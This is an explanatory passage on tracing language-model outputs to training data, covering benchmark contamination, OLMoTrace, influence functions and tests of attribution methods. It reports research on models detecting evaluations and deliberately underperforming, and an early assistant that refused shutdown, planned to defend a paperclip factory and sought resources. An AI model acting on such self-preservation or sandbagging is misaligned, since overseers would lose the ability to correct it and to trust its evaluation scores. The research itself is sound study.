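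A corpus can contain a GSM8K question without the correct answer. Xu and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to sort the dirty GSM8K entries. In DCLM-baseline, 82.6% came with the correct answer in the same form as in the benchmark, and 10.9% came without any correct answer. In the January crawl, the figures were 58% and 30.2%. The rate for SQuAD needs extra caution because SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, so a match may only mean that the corpus contains the Wikipedia article.

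The rates also depend on the cutoffs. In DCLM-baseline, none of the 1,000 HellaSwag entries were dirty, but 341 were suspicious. Exact matching also misses reworded questions, so the real rates may be higher. Most importantly, these rates describe only the corpora. Xu and colleagues did not measure how much a model's score rises when it trains on a dirty entry.

The 24 benchmarks all test knowledge and skills, not safety. But many safety tests are also public lists of prompts, and they can end up in a crawl in the same ways. A model trained on a list of harmful requests with suitable refusals might refuse those requests but still answer reworded versions, so its score would overstate its safety. In a test of dangerous knowledge, memorized answers would instead make the model look more capable, and so less safe, than it is. Barmina and colleagues also cite research in which models detected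 that they were being evaluated or deliberately underperformed. Training on discussions of a test might help a model recognize the test, though neither they nor Xu and colleagues examined this. Before relying on an open model's safety score, evaluators can easily search an index of its training data for the test's questions.

### How OLMoTrace works

Unlike a contamination study, which starts with a known list of questions, OLMoTrace starts with a model's answer and must first identify which parts are worth looking up. Liu and colleagues divide the process into five steps.

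The tool first finds matching spans, which are stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the training data. A span must start and end at word boundaries, and it can contain a period or line break only at its end, so it is never longer than a sentence. It must also be maximal, meaning it is not part of a longer span that meets the same conditions.

The average answer in Liu and colleagues' test had 458 tokens, which makes more than 100,000 possible spans. At most one maximal span can start at each token, so the tool needs only one query per token, to find the longest match starting there.

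The FIND query is the binary search on a suffix array described earlier. If a string is not in the corpus, the search ends at the place in the sorted list where the string would have been. Since the list is in alphabetical order, the suffix that shares the longest beginning with the string must be directly above or below that place. The tool therefore runs FIND on the rest of the answer, compares that text with the two neighboring suffixes, and takes the longer overlap.

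Suppose the corpus is "banana#" again and the model's answer is "anab". In the sorted list, "anab" would fall between "ana#" and "anana#". It shares its first three letters with both, so the longest match is "ana". Starting from the second letter, "nab" would fall between "na#" and "nana#", which gives "na". The third letter gives "a", and the fourth gives "b". The tool then goes through these matches from left to right and keeps each one only if it ends further to the right than the one before. It drops "na" and "a" because they end in the same place as "ana", and keeps "ana" and "b".

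The queries for different starting points are independent, so the tool runs them in parallel, and the disks become the bottleneck. Each search takes about 40 steps, with two disk reads per step. Ai2 split the index into 12 shards, so each token of the answer requires 960 reads. At 80,000 reads per second, the disks can handle a 100-token answer in 1.2 seconds. Liu and colleagues turned off the prefetching that speeds up single infini-gram queries because the extra reads slowed everything else down.

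Many of the matching spans are common phrases, so the second step selects the ones most likely to interest a user. For each span $s$, the tool calculates the span unigram probability, the product of how common its tokens $s_i$ are in the training data:

$$P(s) = \prod_i p(s_i).$$

The probability is low for long spans and for spans with rare tokens. Ten tokens that each make up 1% of the corpus have a probability of $10^{-20}$. Four tokens that each make up one millionth have a probability of $10^{-24}$, so the shorter span ranks higher. The tool keeps the spans with the lowest probabilities, one for every 20 tokens of the answer, or 23 for an answer of average length. An earlier version kept the longest spans instead and found less relevant documents.

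In the third step, the tool retrieves up to ten documents for each span. In the fourth, it merges overlapping spans into one highlighted passage and combines excerpts from the same document. As a result, a highlighted passage does not always appear in full in any one document. Ai2's April 2025 blog post *Going beyond open data* explains that different parts of a passage may come from different documents.

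The last step ranks the documents using BM25, the word-matching formula that did well in the paraphrase test of SoftMatcha 2. The query is the user's prompt together with the model's answer, so a document ranks higher if it shares other words with the conversation besides the matching span. The display uses colors to mark documents as high, medium or low relevance.

### How relevant the documents are

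Liu and colleagues tested the tool on 98 conversations from internal use of the OLMo models at Ai2. The first three steps took an average of 4.46 seconds per answer on a machine with 64 virtual processors, 40 TB of solid-state disks and no graphics processor.

They also rated the documents' relevance from 0 to 3. A document scored 0 for a different topic, 1 for a broader topic, 2 for the right topic in a slightly different context, and 3 for a direct match. In the final version, the first document scored 1.82 on average and the top five scored 1.50. If a score of 2 or more counts as relevant, 63% of the first documents and 55% of the top five were relevant.

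GPT-4o assigned these scores. A human expert rated only an earlier version of the tool, giving the first document 1.90 and the top five 1.43. GPT-4o gave the same version 1.73 and 1.28, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.73 with the expert's. Liu and colleagues then used GPT-4o's ratings on these conversations to tune the tool and don't report a test on new conversations, so the final scores may be somewhat too high. The scale also measures only whether a document is on the right topic, so a document could score 3 without having affected the answer.

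Willison tried OLMoTrace on Olmo 3 Think 32B by asking the model for a conference biography of himself. The biography falsely stated that he had co-founded a company called co:here and worked at Anthropic. None of the documents that OLMoTrace listed were related to him. One, which matched the phrase "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in", was about another man.

This is a single test, but the design of the tool makes such results likely. The number of spans it keeps depends only on the length of the answer, so it can highlight stock phrases when it finds nothing better. And if the model made up the claim about Anthropic by combining names it had encountered separately, the corpus may contain no matching sentence. The irrelevant documents are a sign that the biography was unreliable, but they do not show where the errors came from.

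Ai2 and some press coverage claimed more than this. Ai2's press release said that the tool helps people understand hallucinations and provides the data traces needed for auditing and regulation. According to The Decoder's *Everyone can now trace language model outputs back to their training data*, users can determine whether an answer comes from memorized knowledge, creative combination or pure hallucination. Liu and colleagues are more cautious in the paper. They chose word-for-word overlap only as a rule of thumb for finding influential documents, so they warn against reading matches as causes.

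### What a match establishes

A match shows that the exact words are in the indexed data and identifies at least some of the documents that contain them. Barmina and colleagues tested their own version of the tool, SimpleTrace, on 360 passages from three training corpora. It found the exact text every time and listed the original document for 357 of them. The other three passages each occurred in more than ten documents, and the original was not among the ten it listed.

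A model's output can match training documents word for word without being copied from them, because people write the same ordinary sentences again and again. Barmina and colleagues searched Dolma 3 for 2,000 everyday English sentences from Tatoeba, a collection written by volunteers, and found 826 of them word for word. Some of these matches may be copies from Tatoeba, but many of the sentences are probably common.

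Longer matches are better evidence. When Barmina and colleagues prompted the three models with sentences that were not in the training data, the longest match in each continuation averaged 13 to 18 tokens. When they prompted with the first 50 tokens of a training document, it averaged 25 to 32. The Space Needle sentence has about 15 tokens, so a match of that length is not unusual. Copies of 50 tokens or more are much rarer. When the prompts were sentences that were not in the training data, at most 0.03% of the continuations were that long and occurred in full in a training document. When the prompts came from training documents, 0.14% to 0.52% did.

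A short match can still be informative if the wording is distinctive and the model could have learned it from few other places. In Ai2's best example, the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model gave August 2023 as its knowledge cutoff, although its pretraining data stopped in December 2022. Ai2 used OLMoTrace to find the same claim in post-training examples. It concluded that the model may have learned the claim there, and removed statements about cutoff dates from the post-training data of the 32-billion-parameter model. The explanation is plausible because the date was wrong and the post-training data are small, at 1.7 million of 3.2 billion documents. Ai2 does not report whether the larger model stopped generating such statements, which would have been a stronger test.

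Another of Ai2's examples is less convincing. A model solved a competition problem that required the number of ways to choose 4 things out of 10, and OLMoTrace found the whole calculation in the post-training data. Ai2 writes that the model could easily have memorized it, but a model that had learned to do the calculation would have written the same line. Ai2 could have tested for memorization by giving the model similar problems with numbers that do not occur in the data.

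The absence of a match is weak evidence too. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested whether OLMoTrace could find the source of code whose variables and functions had been renamed. It did well on pieces of 7 tokens, which rarely contained a changed name. In pieces of more than 15 tokens, the new names broke the text into short fragments that also occurred in many other files, and the true source no longer came first. On a 100-point measure of how high the true source ranks, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points lower than a method that compares sets of fingerprints calculated from the code.

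The same weakness affects studies of a model's values. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to moral judgments by OLMo 2 32B in several languages. Little of the text matched the training data, and most matches were in the model's reasoning rather than its verdicts. The paper treats this as evidence that the model was not repeating memorized moral decisions. But a verdict may be only a few words long, and OLMoTrace favors long spans with rare words, so it would seldom highlight a verdict even if the model had memorized it.

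Text search therefore works best for questions about wording, such as whether a model reproduced a license or whether a test question leaked into the training data. It can only suggest which training documents might have caused an output.

### Where the tool is available

OLMoTrace runs in the Ai2 Playground, Ai2's website for chatting with its models. When it launched in April 2025, it covered the 13- and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2 Instruct and a smaller model, OLMoE. By November 2025 it also worked with Olmo 3 Think 32B, the model that Willison tried. In its December newsletter, Ai2 (2025) still presented it as a feature of the Playground. The supported models change as Ai2 releases new ones, so anyone planning a study around the tool should first check that it still covers the model they need.

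Researchers who want to trace thousands of answers need to run the search themselves. Liu and colleagues describe the core of OLMoTrace as open source, but Barmina and colleagues found that the published code only provides access to an infini-gram index and does not include the tracing program. Barmina and colleagues therefore wrote SimpleTrace, an open-source program that ran about 19 times faster than OLMoTrace on text copied from Dolma 3. SimpleTrace merges overlapping spans only if the combined text also occurs in the corpus, so every passage it highlights is a verbatim quotation.

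Users of SimpleTrace still have to build the index. For Olmo 3's pretraining data, the index took up 52 TB and required 60,000 to 70,000 processor-hours to build, or about three weeks on a machine with 128 cores. That is more than twice the time expected from infini-gram's speed on RedPajama.

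## Influence functions for models with billions of parameters

An influence function estimates how a model's behavior would change if a given document were removed from its training data. It does this without retraining, using only the gradients and curvature of the loss at the trained model's parameters.

### Deriving the formula

Suppose that a model has parameters $\theta$ and $N$ training examples $z_1, \dots, z_N$, and that training finds the parameters $\theta^*$ with the lowest average loss

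$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i L(z_i, \theta).$$

Now give one example, $z_m$, slightly more weight by adding $\epsilon L(z_m, \theta)$ to the average. The minimum moves to a new point $\theta^*(\epsilon)$. The slope is zero at the new minimum too, so

$$\nabla J(\theta^*(\epsilon)) + \epsilon \nabla L(z_m, \theta^*(\epsilon)) = 0.$$

Differentiating with respect to $\epsilon$ and then setting $\epsilon = 0$ gives

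$$H \frac{d\theta^*}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(z_m, \theta^*) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{d\theta^*}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1} \nabla L(z_m, \theta^*).$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. It describes the curvature of the loss (how quickly its slope varies as the parameters change).

The last step is to choose an output to explain. It can be any quantity $f(\theta)$ with a gradient, such as the log-probability of "1962" after a prompt about the Space Needle. By the chain rule, the influence of $z_m$ on $f$ is

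$$\frac{df}{d\epsilon} = -\nabla f(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z_m, \theta^*).$$

Every example has a weight of $1/N$, so multiplying the influence by $1/N$ predicts the effect of adding a second copy of $z_m$, and multiplying it by $-1/N$ predicts the effect of removing it.

A one-parameter model illustrates the prediction's accuracy. Suppose the model always outputs the number $\theta$, the training data are 1, 2 and 6, and the loss is $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - y)^2$. The best $\theta$ is the average, 3. The second derivative is 1, and the slope of the loss on the 6 is $3 - 6 = -3$, so $d\theta^*/d\epsilon = 3$. The formula predicts that adding a second 6 raises $\theta$ by 1 to 4, but the true new average is 3.75. It predicts that removing the 6 lowers $\theta$ to 2, but the true average is 1.5. The formula is a linear approximation around the current minimum, so it is inaccurate when one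 example has a third of the total weight. With a million examples, the predicted change would be off by about one part in a million.

A model with two parameters, $a$ and $b$, shows why influence functions use the Hessian. Suppose the model outputs $a$ for 990 of 1,000 examples and $b$ for the other 10, so the curvature is 0.99 for $a$ and 0.01 for $b$. Take one example from each group whose correct answer is 1 higher than the output. Their gradients are the same size, so comparing gradients alone would rate the two examples as equally important. The inverse Hessian multiplies the first gradient by 1.01 and the second by 100. Adding a second copy of each example would raise $a$ by about 0.001 and $b$ by about 0.1, because far fewer examples determine $b$.

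### Why the formula fails for a neural network

The Hessian has an entry for every pair of parameters. For a model with 52 billion parameters, that makes $2.7 \times 10^{21}$ entries, which would take up more than five billion terabytes at 2 bytes each.

Even if a computer could store this matrix, the matrix might not have an inverse. If the toy model had a third parameter that affected none of its outputs, the curvature for that parameter would be zero, and the formula would divide by zero. Large networks have many combinations of parameters that can change without affecting the loss, so they have no single best setting from which to measure a shift.

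Developers also stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, to save money and avoid overfitting, but the derivation assumed a slope of zero. Away from a minimum, the curvature can also be negative in some directions, which reverses the sign of the estimate in those directions.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, worked around these problems for language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest earlier application they knew of was to image models with 300 million parameters. Most of the techniques they used already existed, but nobody had combined them at this scale. Anthropic summarized the results in *Tracing model outputs to the training data*.

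### Damping and the Gauss-Newton approximation

Damping adds a small positive number $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the unused parameter in the toy model has a curvature of 0.01 instead of zero, so the division works. The multiplier for the common example hardly changes, from 1.01 to 1, but the multiplier for the rare example drops from 100 to 50. Damping therefore makes the estimate stable but understates the influence of examples that rely on parameters few other examples use.

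The Gauss-Newton approximation removes negative curvature from the Hessian. Part of the Hessian comes from the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's outputs, and part comes from the curvature of the outputs as a function of the parameters. The Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ keeps only the first part, treating the outputs as linear in the parameters.

For example, if a model outputs $\theta^2$ and has the loss $\frac{1}{2}(\theta^2 - y)^2$, the second derivative of the loss is $4\theta^2 + 2(\theta^2 - y)$, and the Gauss-Newton approximation drops the second term. At $\theta = 0.5$ and $y = 1$, the true curvature is $-0.5$ and the approximation is 1. Once the model fits perfectly, at $\theta = 1$, both are 4. The approximation is never negative for a language model's usual loss, so $G + \lambda I$ always has an inverse, where $I$ is the identity matrix.

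These changes also alter what the formula estimates. Bae and colleagues showed in 2022 that the damped Gauss-Newton version approximates the proximal Bregman response function. This function starts from the model's final parameters, whether or not training has converged, and adjusts them to fit $z_m$ better, with a penalty for changing the parameters or the model's outputs on the rest of the training data. The formula therefore estimates the effect of a small adjustment to the finished model, whereas retraining from scratch could take a different path. For this reason, Grosse and colleagues expect influence functions to miss events such as the formation of new circuits, which are groups of parameters that learn to work together during training.

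### K-FAC and EK-FAC

The matrix $G$ is still as large as the Hessian. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) makes it manageable by treating each layer separately and splitting that layer's curvature into two small matrices. Martens and Grosse introduced K-FAC in 2015 to speed up training.

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, so its share of $G$ has 16 trillion entries. For a single token, the gradient for the weight between input $i$ and output $j$ is a product $a_i s_j$, where $a_i$ is the value of the input and $s_j$ is the slope of the log-probability at the output. In a language model, the entry of $G$ for two weights is the average product of their gradients,

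$$\mathbb{E}[a_i s_j \, a_k s_l] \approx \mathbb{E}[a_i a_k] \, \mathbb{E}[s_j s_l].$$

The gradients in this average use next tokens sampled from the model's own predictions, not taken from the training text. The right-hand side is K-FAC's approximation, which assumes that the inputs and the slopes are independent. The first factor is a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, $A$, and the second is a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, $S$. Together they have 17 million entries. Multiplying every entry of $A$ by every entry of $S$ gives their Kronecker product, $A \otimes S$, which approximates the full matrix of 16 trillion entries. Its inverse is $A^{-1} \otimes S^{-1}$, so a computer only has to invert $A$ and $S$.

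The independence assumption can be quite wrong. Suppose a layer has a single weight and sees two equally common kinds of token. The squared input is 1 and the squared slope is 9 for one kind, and they are 9 and 1 for the other. The average of the products is 9, but K-FAC multiplies the averages and gets $5 \times 5 = 25$.

Eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC (EK-FAC), which George and colleagues published in 2018, fixes this by measuring the curvature directly. It keeps only the eigenvectors of $A$ and $S$, the directions in which these matrices stretch a vector without turning it. Pairing them gives 4 million directions for the example layer. EK-FAC then averages the squared gradient along each direction and stores the results in a diagonal matrix $\Lambda$:

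$$G \approx (Q_A \otimes Q_S) \, \Lambda \, (Q_A \otimes Q_S)^\top,$$

where $Q_A$ and $Q_S$ contain the eigenvectors. For the layer with one weight, this gives the correct value of 9. In larger layers, the directions may still be somewhat off because they come from K-FAC. To apply the damped inverse, the program rotates a gradient into these directions, divides each component by $\Lambda_{ii} + \lambda$, and rotates it back.

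A transformer's gradient is a sum over all the tokens in a sequence, which K-FAC was not designed to handle. Grosse and colleagues computed $A$ and $S$ as if the tokens were independent, then used the exact summed gradients for $\Lambda$. They included only the feed-forward layers, which hold most of a transformer's parameters, and treated the attention layers as fixed. For the example layer, $Q_A$, $Q_S$ and $\Lambda$ take up more than five times as much memory as the weights. For the 52-billion-parameter model, they saved memory by splitting each of $A$ and $S$ into two blocks.

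They compared EK-FAC with LiSSA, an older method that approximates the inverse Hessian iteratively and may need thousands of steps for each query. On small networks and an 810-million-parameter language model, both methods' estimates matched the proximal Bregman response function about equally well, and EK-FAC was orders of magnitude faster over several queries. Both matched it better than comparing gradients without the Hessian did. However, this test did not involve retraining. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of its tests.

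### Choosing which text to score

EK-FAC has to be fitted only once per model. For each query, the program computes $(G + \lambda I)^{-1} \nabla f$ and takes its dot product with the gradient of every candidate training sequence. For a whole pretraining corpus, this takes roughly as much computation as another training pass, so Grosse and colleagues tried two ways of reducing it.

One method, TF-IDF filtering, used a variant of BM25 to pick the 10,000 sequences that best matched the words of each query. The filter takes little compute, but it removes text that influences the output without sharing words with it.

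The other was query batching. A training gradient does not depend on the query, so a program can compute it once, compare it with the gradients of many queries and discard it. This requires keeping all the query gradients in memory, and each is as large as the part of the model under study. Grosse and colleagues compressed each layer's query gradient into the product of two thin matrices of rank 32. In the example layer, that reduces 4 million numbers to 160,000. The compression hardly changed the scores in their tests, and it let hundreds of query gradients fit in memory at once.

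They used batching to scan at least 10 million unfiltered sequences of 512 tokens. They had estimated from the distribution of scores that, for most queries, scanning 5 million would find as many highly influential sequences as the TF-IDF filter did. Ten million sequences are about 5 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of Olmo 3's pretraining data. The scan also covered only a fraction of their own corpus, so it probably missed sequences more influential than any it found.

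### What the influential text looked like

The top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence in the 22-billion-parameter model, depending on the query. An influence of 1 means that adding a second copy of a sequence to the training data would multiply the probability of the output by about 2.7. None of the eight queries that Grosse and colleagues plotted for the largest model had a sequence with an influence above 1, and scores above 0.1 were rare.

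To check that the method could detect memorization, the researchers tested six famous passages, including the Gettysburg Address. The most influential training sequences always contained the passage. For ordinary answers from an AI assistant, they found no clear copying, even among the sequences that TF-IDF had selected for shared words.

The shift from shared wording to shared themes in larger models also appeared for queries other than the plea not to be shut down. The table describes sequences that the paper shows for four of these queries.

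| Query | 810 million parameters | 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant refuses to trade harmlessness for helpfulness | A comment on parody that contains "race to the bottom" | An article on designing the objectives of AI agents |
| A word problem about selling clips | A court case about elevator clips | A calculation of how many friends people have on average |
| A joke account of Justin Bieber as prime minister of Canada | A post about the band Nickelback | A satire about Brexit on a Scottish island |
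| A plan to make as many paperclips as possible | The word "paper" repeated over and over | An essay on machines that seek to preserve themselves |

For simple facts, the difference was smaller. Even the smallest model's top sequences often stated the fact.

The examples make the method look somewhat tidier than it was. Grosse and colleagues usually skipped sequences whose influence was concentrated on a handful of tokens, because these often looked irrelevant. They do not know whether such sequences are errors or genuine influences. In a few cases they also showed a lower-ranked sequence because it was more interesting, such as the paperclip essay, which ranked fourth.

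The larger models also transferred more between languages. Grosse and colleagues took the ten most influential English sequences for each of two queries, one about shutdown and one about the composition of water, and translated the queries into Korean and Turkish. The English sequences had almost no influence on the translated queries in the smallest model, but their influence grew with model size.

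Word order affected influence much more than expected. Grosse and colleagues wrote training sentences about an invented country and measured their influence on the statement "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff". Reworded sentences kept their influence as long as the president's name came last. When the name came first, the influence fell sharply, and deleting the rest of the sentence made no further difference, so the remaining influence came from the name alone. Order also mattered in translation. Putting the Mandarin before the English in one influential sequence reduced its score from 0.116 to 0.030, close to the 0.020 for Mandarin text alone.

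Grosse and colleagues suggest that a transformer's lower layers represent earlier words and its upper layers predict new ones, so learning a fact in one direction doesn't update the parameters needed for the other. They add that real training might overcome this through nonlinear changes that influence functions cannot capture. A page that mentions the 1962 World's Fair before the Space Needle would probably get a low influence score for a prompt that names the Space Needle first, even though the page states the same fact.

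### The shutdown query

Three of the queries came from conversations in which an early version of Anthropic's assistant talked like a misaligned AI. In one, a user asked it to consent to being shut down, and it refused, writing that it enjoyed living and learning. In another, it planned to make paperclips until resources ran out and to defend its factory against attempts to stop production. In the third, it said its goal was to become superintelligent and acquire resources.

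If the assistant had worked out these answers by planning, the influential text might include complex plans. If it was imitating a character, the text should describe similar characters. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential sequence for the shutdown query was a science-fiction scene in which the computer Hal pleads with its crew to stay, and the second was about a man close to death in a desert. For the other two queries, the top sequences were almost all articles about the dangers of powerful AI.

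Grosse and colleagues conclude that the answers came from imitation at an abstract level. They call their results only weak evidence against planning, since a general ability to plan could draw on so many examples that none would rank highly. They also computed the influences on pretrained models smaller than the assistant that gave the answers. The results are therefore evidence about why a model could give such answers before fine-tuning, not about why the finished assistant gave them. They suggest that fiction and articles about dangerous AI can contribute to such behavior, but removing that text and retraining would be a much stronger test.

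### A more accurate inverse

EK-FAC is fast, but extra computation cannot remove the errors that its assumptions introduce. Step-by-step methods like LiSSA can get as close to the exact inverse as the user wants. They rely on the Neumann series, which for a single number $c$ between 0 and 2 is

$$\frac{1}{c} = 1 + (1 - c) + (1 - c)^2 + \dots$$

For the common parameter in the toy model, which has a curvature of 0.99, two terms are enough to reach the inverse of 1.01. For the rare parameter, with a curvature of 0.01, the inverse is 100, but a hundred terms give only 63. Stopping early therefore acts much like extra damping, and it mainly distorts the directions that few examples affect.

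*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen et al., 2025) combines the two approaches in a method called ASTRA, which uses EK-FAC's curvature estimate to rescale each step. If EK-FAC overestimates the rare parameter's curvature as 0.02, the first step gives EK-FAC's own answer, 50, and the next three give 75, 87.5 and 93.75. In the paper's experiments, ASTRA usually converged within 200 steps.

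To measure the benefit, Wang and colleagues retrained models on random halves of their training data and checked how well the influence scores predicted the ranking of the resulting outputs. ASTRA had a rank correlation of around 0.5 in many settings, and often 0.6 when they averaged the scores of several models trained with different random seeds. The largest improvement was for an image classifier, where the averaged ASTRA scores reached 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC. In two further experiments on image data, discarding the directions of low curvature made the scores much worse. Methods that compress gradients may discard the same directions and so produce worse scores too.

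The only language model in these experiments was GPT-2, for which the test required fine-tuning 1,000 models. It remains unclear how much ASTRA would improve the results for a model with 52 billion parameters, where such a test would require too much compute.

Wang and colleagues also applied ASTRA to SOURCE, a method that does not assume training reached a minimum. SOURCE divides the training run into segments and estimates how an example's effect carries through each one. Replacing EK-FAC with ASTRA improved SOURCE's predictions in almost all settings.

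### Models trained in several stages

Most users talk to fine-tuned models, but most of the information in those models comes from pretraining. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends the influence function formula to trace a fine-tuned model's outputs to its pretraining data.

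The simplest approach would be to compute the gradients of pretraining text on the fine-tuned model. This breaks down if fine-tuning replaced the output layer, for instance to turn a language model into a classifier with two outputs. Bao and colleagues instead assume that fine-tuning keeps the parameters close to their pretrained values, and they represent this as a penalty of $\frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta - \theta_{\text{pt}}\rVert^2$ on moving away. With the sign convention used above and without a constant factor, the influence of a pretraining example is

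$$-\nabla f(\theta_{\text{ft}})^\top (H_{\text{ft}} + \alpha I)^{-1} H_{\text{pt}}^{-1} \nabla L(z_m, \theta_{\text{pt}}),$$

where "pt" stands for the pretrained model and "ft" for the fine-tuned one. Read from right to left, the formula computes how the example shifted the pretrained parameters, how much of the shift survived fine-tuning, and how the remainder affects the output. If the fine-tuning data do not depend on a parameter at all, the shift survives in full. If they determine it strongly, little of the shift is left.

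Bao and colleagues used EK-FAC for both Hessians and chose candidate documents by similarity of meaning instead of shared words. On their own fact-tracing benchmark, the two-stage formula outperformed the single-stage version. They also applied it to dolly-v2-3b, a public model fine-tuned to follow instructions, but only in case studies. Feed-forward layers contributed disproportionately to the scores, which supports Grosse and colleagues' decision to leave out attention.

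The assumption of closeness is a weakness because ordinary fine-tuning does not enforce the penalty. Grosse and colleagues also point out that a fine-tuned model's final parameters depend heavily on the path the optimizer took, and influence functions do not represent that path. Reinforcement learning is harder still because the two-stage formula assumes a fixed dataset, while the training text changes as the model does.

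### The cost of each new query

All of these methods still need the gradient of every candidate training sequence. ASTRA's extra steps take little compute compared with a pass over the corpus, and a faster inverse does not shorten that pass. Batching lets many queries share one pass, but only if researchers have all the queries before it begins. Someone who wants to reword the shutdown query after reading its results has to compute the same training gradients again.

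Grosse and colleagues saw no benefit in saving full gradients to disk, because loading them takes longer than computing them. Later methods such as LoGra, TrackStar and LoRIF store compressed gradients. According to *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026), recomputing the gradients makes each query slow, while storing them takes up disk space and compressing them makes the scores less accurate.

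## How attribution scores are tested

An attribution method gives every training document a score, but nobody has a list of correct scores to compare them with. Researchers therefore change the training data or the model and check whether the output changes as the scores predict. Some tests require retraining hundreds of models, while others require a single extra training step. A method can do well on one test and badly on another.

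### Leave-one-out retraining

The most direct test follows the definition of influence. Researchers train one model on the full dataset $D$ and another on the same data without the example $z$. They then compare a measurement $m$ of the two models, such as the log-probability of "1962" after a prompt about the Space Needle:

$$\text{Inf}(z) = m(\theta(D)) - m(\theta(D \setminus z)).$$

Each example tested this way costs a full training run.

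Even with an unlimited budget for retraining, the effect of removing one web page would be hard to measure, because training starts from random parameters and takes the data in random batches, so two runs on identical data produce different models. Suppose that the log-probability of "1962" varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that removing the page lowers its average by 0.001. To measure that difference with a standard error of half its size, researchers would need 80,000 runs with the page and 80,000 without it. If they instead removed a group of pages with a combined effect of 0.1, they would get the same relative precision from eight runs with the group and eight without it.

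Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, argue that leave-one-out retraining is "not broken, just noisy". A method could perfectly predict the average effect of removing training data and still correlate poorly with the results of single retraining runs. Earlier researchers had taken this poor correlation as a failure of the influence estimates.

### Distributional attribution

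Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose treating each training run as a random draw from a distribution of possible models. Attribution then means predicting how removing a training example changes this distribution. They consider measuring the change by the difference in mean, the difference in variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which is how far the values of one distribution have to move to turn it into the other.

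Comparing average predictions over many training runs can miss a page's influence. Suppose every model trained with a certain page gives "1962" a probability of 0.5, while half of the models trained without it give 0.9 and the other half give 0.1. The mean is 0.5 in both cases, even though removing the page changes every model's prediction. In a small regression task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing one training point shifted the average prediction most, while removing a different point made the predictions much less certain.

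Researchers can estimate how a model would change if a training example were removed, without retraining for every example. They train several models on the full data and shift each model's parameters by the estimated effect of removing the example. One way to get this estimate is unrolled differentiation, which follows the effect of an example through every step of a training run. It usually predicts better than influence functions but takes more compute.

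As training continues, the unrolled estimate provably approaches the influence function formula, except for a component in directions where the loss is flat. The proof assumes that step sizes shrink over time and that the run settles in a local minimum, but the loss can have more than one minimum. In a test with a small network that predicts concrete strength, the correlation between the two estimates reached about 0.9 late in training.

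This justifies influence functions better than the classical derivation does, but large language models may not meet the conditions, since developers stop training them early. In practice, a laboratory also usually pretrains a large model only once, so it has one draw from the distribution of possible training outcomes and cannot tell how much another run would have differed.

### The linear datamodeling score

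The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests how well attribution scores predict the effect of training on large groups of examples. Researchers train models on different random subsets of the training data, each often half the full set. To predict a model's output, they add up the scores of the examples in its subset. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs, which is 1 if both give the same order and around 0 if they are unrelated.

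Suppose a method gives four documents, A to D, the scores 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2. Researchers train four models on two documents each and measure the log-probability of the output:

| Subset | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Actual log-probability | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.8 | 1 | −1.0 | 1 |
| A, C | 0.6 | 2 | −1.4 | 3 |
| B, D | 0.1 | 3 | −1.2 | 2 |
| C, D | −0.1 | 4 | −2.0 | 4 |

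With $M$ subsets and a rank difference of $d_i$ for each, the score is

$$1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{M(M^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{4 \times 15} = 0.8.$$

A real test needs far more subsets. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) say in *DATE-LM* that it requires hundreds of retrained models, and they consider it infeasible beyond small language models. Training Olmo 3 Think 32B a hundred times on random halves of its data would cost around $140 million, assuming each run costs half as much as a full one.

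Removing a random half of the training data has a much larger effect than removing one document, so training noise is less of a problem for the linear datamodeling score (LDS). However, a good LDS doesn't guarantee that the highest-ranked documents are the right ones, and those matter most to someone tracing a model's plea not to be shut down. Each random half leaves out some important documents and many unimportant ones, and the result depends on their combined small contributions.

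### Cheaper tests

The tail-patch score tests an attribution method without retraining the model. Researchers run one extra training step on the finished model, using the examples the method retrieved, and measure how much the probability of the target output rises. If one method's examples raise the probability from 2% to 2.6% and another's raise it to 2.2%, the first method scores 0.6 percentage points and the second 0.2. Chang and colleagues used this test in their comparison with keyword search.

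A single training step takes very little compute compared with pretraining, so the test is practical for large models. But it measures how much the finished model would learn from a document now, which can differ from how much it learned from that document earlier. If the model has memorized a page, the loss on that page is close to zero, and so is its gradient. The page would get a low tail-patch score even if it was the original source of the fact.

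Another approach is to remove the top-ranked examples, retrain, and compare the result with a model retrained after removing the same number of random examples. This takes at least two training runs per query, and more if the effect is small relative to the noise. It comes closest to what a developer would do with attribution scores, which is to delete the suspect data and retrain. Unlearning avoids retraining by adjusting the finished model to raise its loss on the top-ranked examples. This takes much less compute, but it can damage other abilities, and the adjusted model may differ from one that never trained on those examples.

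Researchers can also plant examples in the training data and check how highly a method ranks them. This takes one training run, often only a fine-tuning run, and the correct answer is known in advance. A common measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision at the ranks where the planted examples appear. If a method places three planted examples at ranks 1, 2 and 10, the precision at those ranks is 1, 1 and 0.3, so the score is about 0.77. Planted examples often look different from the rest of the data, so a method may find them by their style without measuring their effect on the model.

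### Are influence estimates fragile?

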